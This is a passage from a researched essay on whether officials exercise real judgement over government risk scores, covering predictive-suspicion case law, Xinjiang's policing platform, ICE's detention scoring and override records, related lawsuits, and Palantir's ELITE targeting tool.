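The American law professor Andrew Ferguson compared crime forecasts with informants' tips in his 2012 article "Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion". He argued that a forecast can add to an officer's suspicion, but the officer also has to see something that supports it. A burglary forecast for a street might strengthen an officer's suspicion of a man trying door handles there, but it would not allow the officer to stop everyone on the street.

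A flag on a named person is harder to deal with. In "Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion" (2015), Ferguson pointed out that the rules on stops developed when officers usually knew nothing about a stranger except what they could see. Now they can look up the stranger's record, associates and movements in seconds. These are facts about an individual, so they seem to satisfy the law, and an officer with enough of them could make almost anyone look suspicious. Ferguson wanted courts to require a close connection between the data and the suspected crime. He also noted that data could clear people, which would have helped Schott if anyone had checked his employer's appointments.

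Michael Rich, another American legal scholar, argued in a 2016 article that the output of what he called an "automated suspicion algorithm" can never be enough on its own to justify a stop. The law requires someone to consider the totality of the circumstances, and an algorithm's output is based only on the data it receives. An officer may see a child seat, a delivery uniform or a sales brochure that is missing from that data. Rich would let the officer count the prediction as one factor, but a person would still have to make the final assessment.

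Drug dogs complicate this argument. In *Florida v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that a trained dog's alert can establish probable cause, although a dog cannot explain itself or weigh the totality of the circumstances. One could argue that a well-tested algorithm deserves the same treatment, but a dog reacts to a smell coming from a particular car, whereas a travel pattern shows only that the car moves as some smugglers' cars do. Relying on that pattern again raises the problem of convicting people on group statistics. Trainers can also test a dog by hiding drugs in some cars and not others, and the defence may challenge the results, though a dog can still be wrong, as Schott found.

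Rich's argument shows why an officer should keep thinking after he receives a flag, but it does not follow that the flag must be weak evidence. If independent tests found that 60 per cent of flagged cars contained drugs, it would be odd to insist that the officer had no reasonable suspicion until he noticed something else.

### What the officer would need to know

Nobody has published such a test of the Border Patrol's program, and former officials give conflicting accounts. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. An official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

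The 85 per cent may be true of the cars that one experienced agent chose, but it may not be true of all the cars the software flags. An officer who receives a flag needs to know in what share of all stops made after similar flags on similar roads officers found evidence of the suspected crime. As with the Hurricane Score, the officer also needs to know which facts the program has already counted, such as a rental car, to avoid counting them twice.

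The smuggling example from the beginning shows why the success rate matters. Only 0.89 per cent of the flagged drivers were smugglers. Suppose an officer stops a flagged driver for speeding and sees that she is nervous, and that 60 per cent of smugglers and 30 per cent of innocent drivers are nervous when police stop them. Among the 10,089 flagged drivers, 54 smugglers and about 3,000 innocent people would be nervous if stopped, so the chance that she is a smuggler rises to about 1.8 per cent. To reach even 10 per cent, the bottom of the range commentators usually give for reasonable suspicion, the officer would need to see something about 12 times as common among smugglers as among innocent flagged drivers.

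### Xinjiang, where a flag was often enough

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, did not have to persuade an independent judge that a flag justified a stop. From about 2016 they used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to people's homes. Most of those it targeted were Uyghurs and other Muslims. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2019, describes what the organisation found when it reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform. Officials using the app were told to look out for people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours, often left home by the back door or enthusiastically collected money for mosques. The app also treated dozens of common phone tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks, as suspicious.

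Later that year the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese government documents that give figures for one week in June 2017. The platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of the list. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabricated, and the government described the camps as vocational training centres.

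The leaked instructions in Xinjiang directed officials to investigate flagged people individually, so a flag did not lead automatically to a camp. But another bulletin, about users of a file-sharing app, directed officials to send people for "concentrated training" if they could not rule out suspicion. A flagged person therefore stayed under suspicion until an official was satisfied that it was unfounded, whereas under *Terry* an officer who cannot explain his suspicion has to let the person go.

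Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the region. Only about a tenth of the entries mentioned terrorism or extremism. Officials had detained one woman because the platform flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". She had received calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister.

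## Whether officials depart from what the tool recommends

Agencies often defend their risk scores by pointing out that officials can override them. Counting the overrides is one way to test this defence. If there are hardly any, officials may have stopped judging cases for themselves, or they may simply agree with the tool. The direction of the overrides also matters, because an officer who overrides only recommendations to release gives no protection against a mistaken recommendation to detain. ICE's detention tool, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), has unusually detailed records of how often officers override it and in which direction.

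### How ICE scored a detainee

ICE introduced the RCA in 2012 as a reform. According to *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019), Obama administration officials expected ICE officers to favour detention and hoped a standard score would "nudge" them away from it. By early 2013 officers had to run the tool for almost every adult they took into custody, at least 350,000 people a year. ICE kept the scoring rules secret until Evans and Koulish published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), after a long freedom-of-information lawsuit.

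An officer first asks about illness, pregnancy, caring responsibilities and other "special vulnerabilities". The software checks whether the law requires detention, then adds up points for danger to the public and risk of flight. Most of the danger score comes from criminal records, and the officer fills in most of the flight score from an interview. The table gives some of the original weights.

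| Fact about the person | Points in 2012 |
|---|---|
| **Danger to the public** | |
| Charge that brought the person to ICE's attention | 2 to 7, by severity |
| The same, if the charge is drink-driving or domestic violence | 7 |
| Suspected gang membership | 7 |
| **Risk of flight** | |
| Final deportation order with no appeal pending | +5 |
| No stable address | +2 |
| Six months or more at the same address | −1 |
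| Lives with immediate family | −1 |
| Spouse or child who is a US citizen | −2 |
| Valid government identification | −1 |
| Has a lawyer | −1 |

A danger score of 4 or less was low and 12 or more was high. A flight risk score of −5 or less was low and 2 or more was high. The software used the two ratings to make one of four recommendations: release under supervision, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which left the choice to an official. It recommended release only for people who scored low on both.

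A woman would have a low flight score of −6 if she lived with her American husband, had kept the same address for two years, and had a lawyer and valid identification. If ICE found her after police charged her with driving without a licence, she would get 2 danger points and a recommendation for release. If the charge was drink-driving, she would get 7 points, even without a conviction, and a supervisor would have to decide.

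The software also recommended how secure a detainee's housing should be. For that recommendation, it scored drink-driving and domestic violence by their ordinary severity, without the extra points. Evans and Koulish reasonably see this as a sign that the designers did not think the extra points measured danger. They also asked ICE for the data behind the weights and received none.

ICE acknowledged that the score left out some relevant facts, such as conditions in the person's country of origin and whether the person had come to the United States as a child. Supervisors, who made the final decision, were supposed to consider such facts, but had to click on a link to see a list of them. They did not have to open the individual answers behind a score. They had to write a justification only if they overrode the recommendation.

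### How officers' objections changed the tool

Early in 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the software's recommendations. The table compares the recommendations from that time with the supervisors' decisions.

| | Software's recommendation | Supervisors' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain, bond possible | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor to determine | 20% | – |

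Supervisors detained far more people without bond than the tool recommended, but they also released more. Some overrides corrected a fault in the software. The most common reason for an override was that the tool had recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast deportation procedure for which the law requires detention. ICE rewrote the tool's rule for these cases later in 2013.

The next most common reason was drink-driving. In about 30 per cent of cases with such a charge or conviction, supervisors refused the bond that the tool had recommended. Some ICE offices automatically detained all these people, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. A supervisor who overrides a score because his office never gives bond to drink-drivers is replacing a national rule with a local one rather than judging the individual case.

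Koulish and Calvo counted how often officers recorded a written dissent in 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, a period in which ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. Under the version used in the year after the 2012 election, officers dissented from 32.6 per cent of low danger ratings and 17.8 per cent of high ones. Under the version used from May 2015 to October 2016, they dissented from 20.3 per cent of low ratings and 1.7 per cent of high ones, so they almost never objected that a high rating overstated the danger. (One caption in the paper swaps two of these numbers, but officers dissented more from low ratings either way.)

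Koulish and Calvo call this gap a "punitive bias". The gap alone does not prove bias, because officers may have known of real dangers that the tool missed. Changes over time are harder to explain that way. Overall dissent rose from about 4 to almost 14 per cent as the 2016 election approached, although the algorithm stayed the same. The gap was still larger nearer the election in a statistical model that adjusted for changes in the mix of cases. Dissent from low ratings also jumped to 53 per cent two days after the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on 26 September 2016, compared with an average of 26 per cent over the surrounding weeks. The size of that jump is uncertain, because the paper's regression for the same period gives an average of only 7.4 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with 26.

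ICE responded to the overrides by changing the tool's scoring. In January 2014 headquarters told its offices that the new scoring would match their decisions more closely and bring "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". The changes raised drug possession, except for marijuana, from low to moderate severity, and lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 points to 3. Previously, someone with a single recent conviction for possessing cocaine scored 2 and could be recommended for release. They now scored 4, which counted as medium danger and sent the decision to a supervisor.

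Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the changes on supervisors' decisions to detain, not on any evidence that people rated low had committed new crimes after release. This resembles the feedback loop in forecasts of where crime will happen, except that officials' preferences, rather than arrest records, shaped the tool. Some of the 2014 edits made the tool more lenient, by giving more credit for family ties and fewer points for petty theft. The edits make a falling override rate hard to interpret. Officers may override the tool less often because the agency has changed it to match their decisions, or because it now returns "supervisor to determine" instead of a recommendation they could override.

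In February 2015 ICE rewrote the flight score to follow the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 received 14 points, and 9 was enough for a high rating. Community ties could now subtract at most 6 points, so a recent arrival with every possible tie would still score 8, too high for a release recommendation. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. It became more lenient in one way, because most traffic offences no longer counted towards danger. A recent border crossing may give the government a reason to prioritise a deportation case, but it does not show that the person will miss a hearing.

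### The month ICE removed "release"

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The tool began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (*Journal of Law and Economics*), used this sudden change to measure how much the software influenced officers.

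The method is called regression discontinuity in time. People ICE arrested just before 5 June should have been much like those it arrested just after, so a sharp break in release rates on that date probably comes from the change rather than from differences between the detainees. Hausman found that the share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent.

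Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. If they had been deciding each case on its facts and using the tool only as advice, they could have kept releasing the same kinds of people by overriding more of the new recommendations. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

Before the change, ICE officers overrode the tool's recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. In research on criminal bail that Hausman cites, by contrast, judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain. He suggests that ICE officers may follow detention recommendations so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. They may also fear being blamed for a release that goes wrong, as with the Hurricane Score.

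Hausman could not fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of the orders that came with it. ICE announced the change in an email saying that the tool's recommendations would now comply with Trump's executive orders on immigration, according to *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020), a court filing by lawyers for detainees. Some officers may have responded to the email rather than to the tool's recommendations. ICE also changed the flight scores on the same day, and Hausman could not tell how much of the effect came from that. Either way, ICE halved releases with a software update that the public did not know about.

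### The New York lawsuit

The effect was much stronger in New York. The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders sued in February 2020, claiming that ICE's New York office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. They relied on an analysis by Hausman, then a doctoral student, which Judge Hellerstein set out in his opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*. The figures below are for people whom the tool rated low risk for both danger and flight.

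| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People rated low on both | 874 | 322 |
| Released outright | 348 | 9 |
| Given bond | 61 | 3 |
| Share released or given bond | 47% | 4% |

ICE denied that it had a no-release policy. William Joyce, a senior official in the New York office, said that its officers considered each case individually, that 2,108 of their 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved someone with a criminal conviction or pending charges, and that more people were failing to appear at hearings. This might explain a fall in releases overall, but it is a much weaker explanation for the fall among people whom the tool had rated low on both risks, especially since the June 2017 edits seem to have made a low flight rating harder to get. Belsher and colleagues found that the new rules gave 14 points to everyone who had entered without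 inspection, however long ago.

Jose Velesaca, the Ecuadorean man after whom the case is named, had two convictions for drink-driving. An immigration judge also refused him bond, but he had to wait nearly five weeks in detention for that decision. The lawsuit alleged that immigration judges granted bond to about 40 per cent of the ICE detainees who got a full hearing. This suggests that officials outside ICE's chain of command often saw reasons for release. It does not show that 40 per cent of all ICE's decisions were wrong, because detainees with good prospects may be more likely to reach a hearing.

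On 31 March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading through jails, Hellerstein ordered the office to stop using any practice "more stringent or onerous" than those in force before 6 June 2017. ICE asked him to replace that order with one barring it from denying release without an individual decision. He refused in July, calling the proposed wording "useless" because it did not identify the unlawful conduct.

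The office's response shows why he was wary of that wording. An agency can require officials to give reasons without getting them to reconsider anything. The office introduced a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons, and gave two short training sessions. In November 2020 an ICE manager, Judith Almodovar, testified that "we didn't change any practices. We only added the worksheet." Officers were still consulting the version of the tool that could not recommend release. The detainees' lawyers said the completed worksheets contained factual errors and left out facts in the detainees' favour, and Almodovar testified that nobody was assigned to review them.

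The two sides settled in March 2022. The agreement entitled everyone covered by the case to a fair, individual assessment for release, as The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* explains. ICE still denied ever having had a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

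Three years later the lawyers went back to court. Between January 2024 and February 2025 the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody, according to the motion described in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025). President Biden was in office for most of that period, so a change of president does not explain the figures. The court found that ICE had not complied. Newsday reported that from the settlement until February 2025 only 0.8 per cent of cases had ended in release and 0.4 per cent in bond, fewer than before. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that the order keeps the office under monitoring until it complies.

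Mijente still counted the RCA among the tools in use in 2024. It is hard to say how much the tool now influences decisions in New York, because an office that releases about one person in a hundred has little need for a recommendation. The original tool would not necessarily have helped these detainees either, because an agency can keep detaining people it considers low-risk even when the scores make this visible.

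### Other rules for saying no

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should pursue, including those of people facing removal from the country. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, after a long dispute over disclosure, showed that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office says that staff review every recommendation. Even so, the extra work gives an official with a full queue a reason to agree that is unrelated to the merits of the case. Asking for a sentence of explanation for either decision, at least in a random sample of cases, would remove that incentive.

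In Spain, police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. After a woman reports violence, an officer answers a questionnaire and the software assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection she receives. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so an override can only increase her protection, the reverse of ICE's practice. Yet the research group Eticas reported in its 2022 external audit that officers kept the computed level in about 95 per cent of cases.

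The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women in the system. VioGén had rated 55 of them as being at negligible or low risk. Killings are rare and most women in the system have low ratings, so many deaths will occur in that group even if the ratings are sound. But when a woman with a low rating is in danger, an officer who questions the score may be her only chance of more protection. The interior ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2 in January 2025 and abolished the lowest level, under which police could treat a woman as facing no appreciable risk. This guarantees at least some attention to every case, but it does not make officers any more likely to notice when a low rating is wrong.

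Louisiana no longer lets its parole board override a risk score. Under a law that took effect in August 2024, only prisoners whom a program called TIGER rates as low-risk may ask the board for release. The score relies on facts from before the person went to prison, such as work history and age at first arrest, so prisoners can do little to improve it. In 2025 ProPublica and Verite News described Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who lost his parole hearing because of a moderate score. They estimated that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had scores too high to qualify. The law makes eligibility consistent, because board members cannot favour one prisoner over another with the same score. But the board can no longer correct the score's mistakes, because it never meets the people the score excludes.

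A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers randomly choose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a checklist used to predict missed hearings and new crimes before trial. The judge was free to ignore the score. Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases and found that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the decisions with what defendants did and found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's own.

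That conflicts with the bail research of Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The two tools differ, and the judges may too. An agency therefore cannot tell from its override rate whether its decisions are good until it knows how accurate its own tool and officials are.

### What experiments find

Field data rarely show why an official agreed with a tool, but in an experiment researchers can give people the same case with different advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) did this in the Netherlands in three studies of decisions about school staff. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

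People who believed that a machine had made the prediction did not follow it more often, so there was no sign of automation bias in the first study, of 605 participants, or in the later ones. In the second study, of 904, participants followed advice more readily if it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an expert or an algorithm. This pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, did not appear in the third study, of 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after the Dutch welfare scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but untested.

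Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not increase their trust. Officers who work like this can reject bad recommendations that seem wrong to them, but they will also reject good ones that contradict their prejudices.

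ICE's records fit this pattern better than they fit simple deference to machines. Officers resisted the tool's recommendations to release people but accepted its recommendations to detain them. The halving of releases in 2017 is also consistent with this pattern, because officers who were already inclined to detain people no longer received recommendations to release them.

A larger experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, tested whether human overseers would correct a discriminatory program. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an algorithm. They were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Participants saw recommendations one case at a time, which makes discrimination hard to detect, just as a Dutch probation officer could not see from a single file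 that OxRec was out of date. These were private-sector decisions, so officials with legal training might do better, but they would face the same difficulty.

### Does oversight make bad tools respectable?

Ben Green thinks such evidence undermines much of the law on government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise automated advice. He first argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask. They struggle to judge how accurate a tool is, and they override it in the wrong cases.

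Green's second claim is that the policies can make matters worse because they legitimise flawed tools. Suppose a city wants to buy a risk score that performs poorly for one ethnic group. A rule on oversight lets the city go ahead by promising that an officer will review every result, when it would otherwise have to defend the score itself. The promise reassures the public although nobody has tested whether officers can spot the errors, and if something goes wrong the city can blame the officer. Green would require an agency to show that the proposed oversight works before it uses a tool.

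Officials sometimes catch a tool's mistakes, and removing them from the decision would leave nobody to do so. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. The researchers found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. The workers had heard the caller's account and could consult the family's records, which gave them information to check the score against.

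This weakens Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it supports his demand for evidence, since the researchers could only show that oversight worked by comparing the workers' decisions with corrected scores. ICE could have run a similar check. It had a record of every override and knew early on that supervisors were refusing bond to drink-drivers because of local policy. It could have checked what happened to the people who were released to see whether the supervisors' fears were justified. Instead, it changed the scores to match the supervisors' decisions.

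## Whether ICE's targeting tools leave room for judging the individual case

ICE's detention tool scores people after officers have arrested them, but officers use two newer programs before the arrest. Palantir's ELITE helps them decide where to look for people to deport, and a phone app called Mobile Fortify helps them identify the person in front of them. Officers using either program can still ask the person questions, listen to the answers and leave without making an arrest. Whether they do so depends partly on what the programs show them and partly on how many arrests their superiors expect that day.

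### Palantir's place in ICE

Palantir, an American company that sells software for combining records from many databases, has run ICE's Investigative Case Management system since 2014. Agents use the system to keep case files and search other agencies' records. In *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign*, a critical account for the ACLU, Feng and Stanley (2026) report that a search can return information including a person's schooling, family relationships, phone records and work address.

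Palantir's work for ICE used to centre on criminal investigations, but in 2025 it moved into deportations. That April, ICE agreed to pay about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, an extension to the system. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, its stated functions are to help ICE identify and arrest the people it most wants to remove, such as violent criminals, gang members and people who have overstayed their visas; to track people who leave the country on their own, with "near real-time visibility"; and to make the logistics of deportation more efficient. Palantir was due to deliver a prototype that September.

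ELITE's full name, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, appears in a separate $29.9 million addition to Palantir's contract, which also began in September 2025. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) point out in *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis, that it is unclear whether ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS or separate from it. ICE awarded the ImmigrationOS work without competitive bidding, arguing that the work was urgent and only Palantir could do it.

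ICE gave similar reasons in January 2026 for keeping Palantir on the older system. It had considered 42 suppliers but thought moving its data to a new one would be too risky, according to heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system*. That may be true, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues warn that an agency can become dependent on a supplier and then cite that dependence as a reason never to invite competitors.

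### From a pin on the map to an arrest

Most of what outsiders know about ELITE comes from one officer's testimony and a leaked user guide, both of which 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described in January 2026.

The program first gathers addresses. The sources named in the guide include the Department of Health and Human Services, the agency that handles visa and citizenship applications, and "CLEAR", which is probably a commercial database of personal records sold by Thomson Reuters. An officer then opens a map with a pin for each person ICE might want to deport. The officer can filter the pins by criminal record, location or operation, and select people one at a time or draw a shape on the map to see everyone inside it. The officer can also look up people ICE already knows about, up to 50 at once.

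Selecting a person opens a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth, immigration file number and full address. The dossier also gives the address's source and an "address confidence score" out of 100, which depends on that source and how recent the address is. The guide's two example scores are 98.95 and 77.25.

A supervisor approves the selections before officers go out to make arrests. The guide also reminds officers to "make sure you do your due diligence on each target to confirm removability". A pin does not establish that ICE may deport someone, so an officer still has to check whether, for example, the person has won an asylum case or become a citizen since the record was made.

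At least two officials have a chance to consider each case, but this may not hold for what the guide calls special operations. These concern "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action", and officers can filter the map to show only such a group. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that, according to the guide, ELITE's normal safeguards may need to be switched off during these operations. An officer working through such a list has little reason to ask whether a particular person should be a priority, because superiors have already decided that for the whole group.

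The addresses can be wrong in ways an officer would not suspect, because a patient may have given a relative's address or moved since her last appointment. HHS oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Democratic state attorneys general, who are fighting ICE in court over these records, complained of its "inability to identify Medicaid records in its possession", LAist reported. The digital rights group EFF objects that Palantir, when answering questions about ELITE, cited legal authority in general without identifying the law that permits this use of Medicaid data.

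The people concerned could correct some of these mistakes if they knew about them. US law requires federal agencies to notify people before acting against them based on certain data-matching programs, and to let them verify the information. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether ELITE legally counts as such a program and found no public record of a matching agreement between the agencies. This law is part of the Privacy Act, which protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most of the people ELITE is meant to find could not rely on it anyway.

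### Ten people on one block

Suppose an officer draws a shape around a city block and finds ten people listed there, each with an address score of 60. Assume the scores are calibrated, so 60 per cent of such addresses are right, and the errors are independent, so one wrong address does not make another more likely to be wrong.

| | One listed person | Ten listed people on one block |
|---|---|---|
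| Expected number who really live there | 0.6 | 6 |
| Chance that none of them lives there | 40% | 0.01% |
| Chance that any particular one lives there | 60% | 60% |

Each of the ten addresses has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.4 to the power of ten, which is about 0.01 per cent, or one in 9,500. A commander who sends a team to this block can therefore be practically certain that at least one person on the list lives there, even though the evidence about each person is weak.

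Both assumptions could be wrong. If the ten people are an extended family who would all have moved together, the chance that none of them is still there goes back up to 40 per cent. The scores may also be poorly calibrated; ICE has published no test of how often an address with a score of 60 is correct. Even if the address is correct, the person may not be at home when the officers arrive.

The scores also give the officers no information about anyone else on the block. If 200 people live there and six are on the list, a resident whom officers stop at random has a 3 per cent chance of being on it. That is well below 10 per cent, the lowest figure usually given for reasonable suspicion. However, the dossiers include photographs of the people on the list, so officers could protect the neighbours by comparing faces before stopping anyone.

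In January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem defended the practice of officers in Minneapolis demanding that people near their operations prove they were citizens. She called it "targeted enforcement" and said officers might ask the people around a target who they were and have them "validate their identity", according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, replied that standing near an ICE operation is no sign that someone is in the country illegally.

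Officers may question anyone who is free to leave, but they need reasonable suspicion to detain someone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated that rule in September 2025, when the Supreme Court allowed immigration patrols in Los Angeles to resume. He also treated the large number of people living illegally in the area as one relevant circumstance, so government lawyers might offer a cluster of pins on ELITE's map as similar evidence. On the imaginary block, though, that evidence supports only a 3 per cent probability, and an officer would have to find further grounds for suspicion in the person's own behaviour.

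### The Woodburn raid

On 30 October 2025, immigration officers waited in unmarked SUVs outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon, a largely Latino town with many farm workers. They broke the window of a van, pulled out a 45-year-old woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A, and scanned her face with the Mobile Fortify app. Her lawyers say officers arrested her and more than 30 other people in a "dragnet".

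Several officers had to explain themselves to a federal judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, that December. One, known only as JB, compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it shows "how many people are living in this area" and how likely they are to be there. If the map has a single pin at a house and only a 10 per cent likelihood that the person lives there, he said, "you're not going to go there", and officers go somewhere denser instead. JB suggested that officers had used ELITE in this way to find leads for Woodburn.

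JB knew that the program gave only probabilities. He said only that its information came from "all kinds of sources". The dossier names the source of each address, but that helps only an officer who knows how reliable each source is.

After choosing the area, officers checked number plates, then matched faces, then detained people, according to Biometric Update's reconstruction of the testimony. One officer had described the area in a text message as "target rich". JB explained that officers had checked several plates there and found vehicles registered to people with "either a criminal or immigration nexus". Feng and Stanley report that agents used "immigration nexus" for anyone who had ever dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalised citizens. On that definition, a van could attract officers because its owner had successfully applied for citizenship.

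In *Kansas v. Glover*, the deputy at least knew from a database that the truck's owner could not legally drive. A record of contact with an immigration agency does not show that anyone committed an offence, and it contains no information about the passengers.

JB's team of nine to 12 officers also had oral instructions, "not in writing", to aim for eight arrests a day, The Daily Beast reported. The government's lawyer objected when the other side called this a quota, according to Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*, but Kasubhai overruled him. The day after the raid, Camilla Wamsley, who ran ICE's operations in Oregon, Washington and Alaska, said in court that she had set a goal of 30 arrests a day for the region. That was twice the 2024 goal, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *It Happened Thursday, Biggest Immigration Raid in Oregon Since Trump 2.0*.

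A team would need at least 14 addresses scored at 60 to expect eight correct ones, so a block with ten pins is much more attractive than ten pins scattered across a county. An arrest goal also gives officers a reason to arrest people who were never on the list. An officer who hears a good explanation and lets someone go has to find another person to arrest before the end of his shift.

### What the injunction requires

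M-J-M-A went to court on the day of her arrest, and ICE released her within days. Victor Cruz Gamez, a 56-year-old grandfather who had lived in the United States since 1999, later joined her case. Officers had arrested him on his way home from work and held him for three weeks, although he had a valid work permit and a pending visa application.

Their lawyers argued that ICE was violating both the Fourth Amendment and immigration law. Kasubhai issued an injunction on 4 February 2026 and explained it in a longer opinion on 27 February. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* shows that the injunction rests on the immigration law argument. Immigration law lets an officer arrest someone without a warrant only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get one. Kasubhai found a pattern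 of officers in Oregon making such arrests without considering whether the person was likely to escape. He concluded that the plaintiffs would probably win under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to set aside unlawful agency policies.

He ordered the arresting agent to decide before each warrantless arrest, based on facts about that person, whether there is probable cause to think the person will escape. ICE must also report every 30 days on its warrantless arrests in Oregon and the circumstances of each.

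The order requires case-specific judgement but places no limits on ELITE. Biometric Update reports that Kasubhai doubted the accuracy of the program's leads and worried that it could sweep in people lawfully in the country. An address score cannot establish the finding he requires. A high score may even count against it, because an officer who is 98.95 per cent sure where someone lives can usually get a warrant and come back. For people already on ICE's list, officers could have an administrative warrant before they set out. The order should therefore make the most difference to people whom officers come across by chance.

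ICE's leaders accept some version of the rule. A week before the injunction, the agency's acting head, Todd Lyons, told agents in a memo that they need either an administrative warrant or probable cause to believe that the person is likely to escape from the scene, as Rush (2026) reported in *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there’s a risk*. How much this limits agents depends on what "from the scene" means. If it covers anyone who might walk away before a supervisor can sign a warrant, nearly every pedestrian would meet the condition.

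The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 6 April 2026, and in June it asked Kasubhai to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. According to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, he certified the case as a class action on 24 June, after certifying it provisionally in February, and the case was still active in November. The New York lawsuit shows that such orders can achieve little, but nobody there had the job of reviewing officers' reasons, whereas the plaintiffs' lawyers in Oregon can demand information about particular arrests.

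### An address tool, according to DHS

DHS describes ELITE much more modestly than JB did. In its January 2026 inventory, DHS used the exemption in OMB's rules to classify ELITE and 45 other active tools as not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

| | DHS's inventory | The guide and the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| What ELITE produces | "Normalized address data", extracted from records such as warrants | A map of possible targets, each with a photograph, a dossier and an address score |
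| Its part in decisions | Not a "principal basis" for any decision with significant effects | Officers use it to choose which areas to go to |
| Human checks | "Human oversight and additional verification steps" | A supervisor approves selections and officers should confirm removability, but some safeguards may be off during special operations |

The two accounts could both be true. DHS may have classified only the part of ELITE that uses generative AI to extract addresses from documents, and treated the map and dossiers as ordinary software. The law requires DHS to list its uses of AI, not all its software. But officers use the whole product, and an agency that took this approach could keep almost any targeting tool out of the high-impact category by assessing only one small step within it.

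Because of this classification, OMB's minimum practices do not apply to ELITE. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that he found it "jarring". Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone could challenge the classification.

### Matching a face in the street

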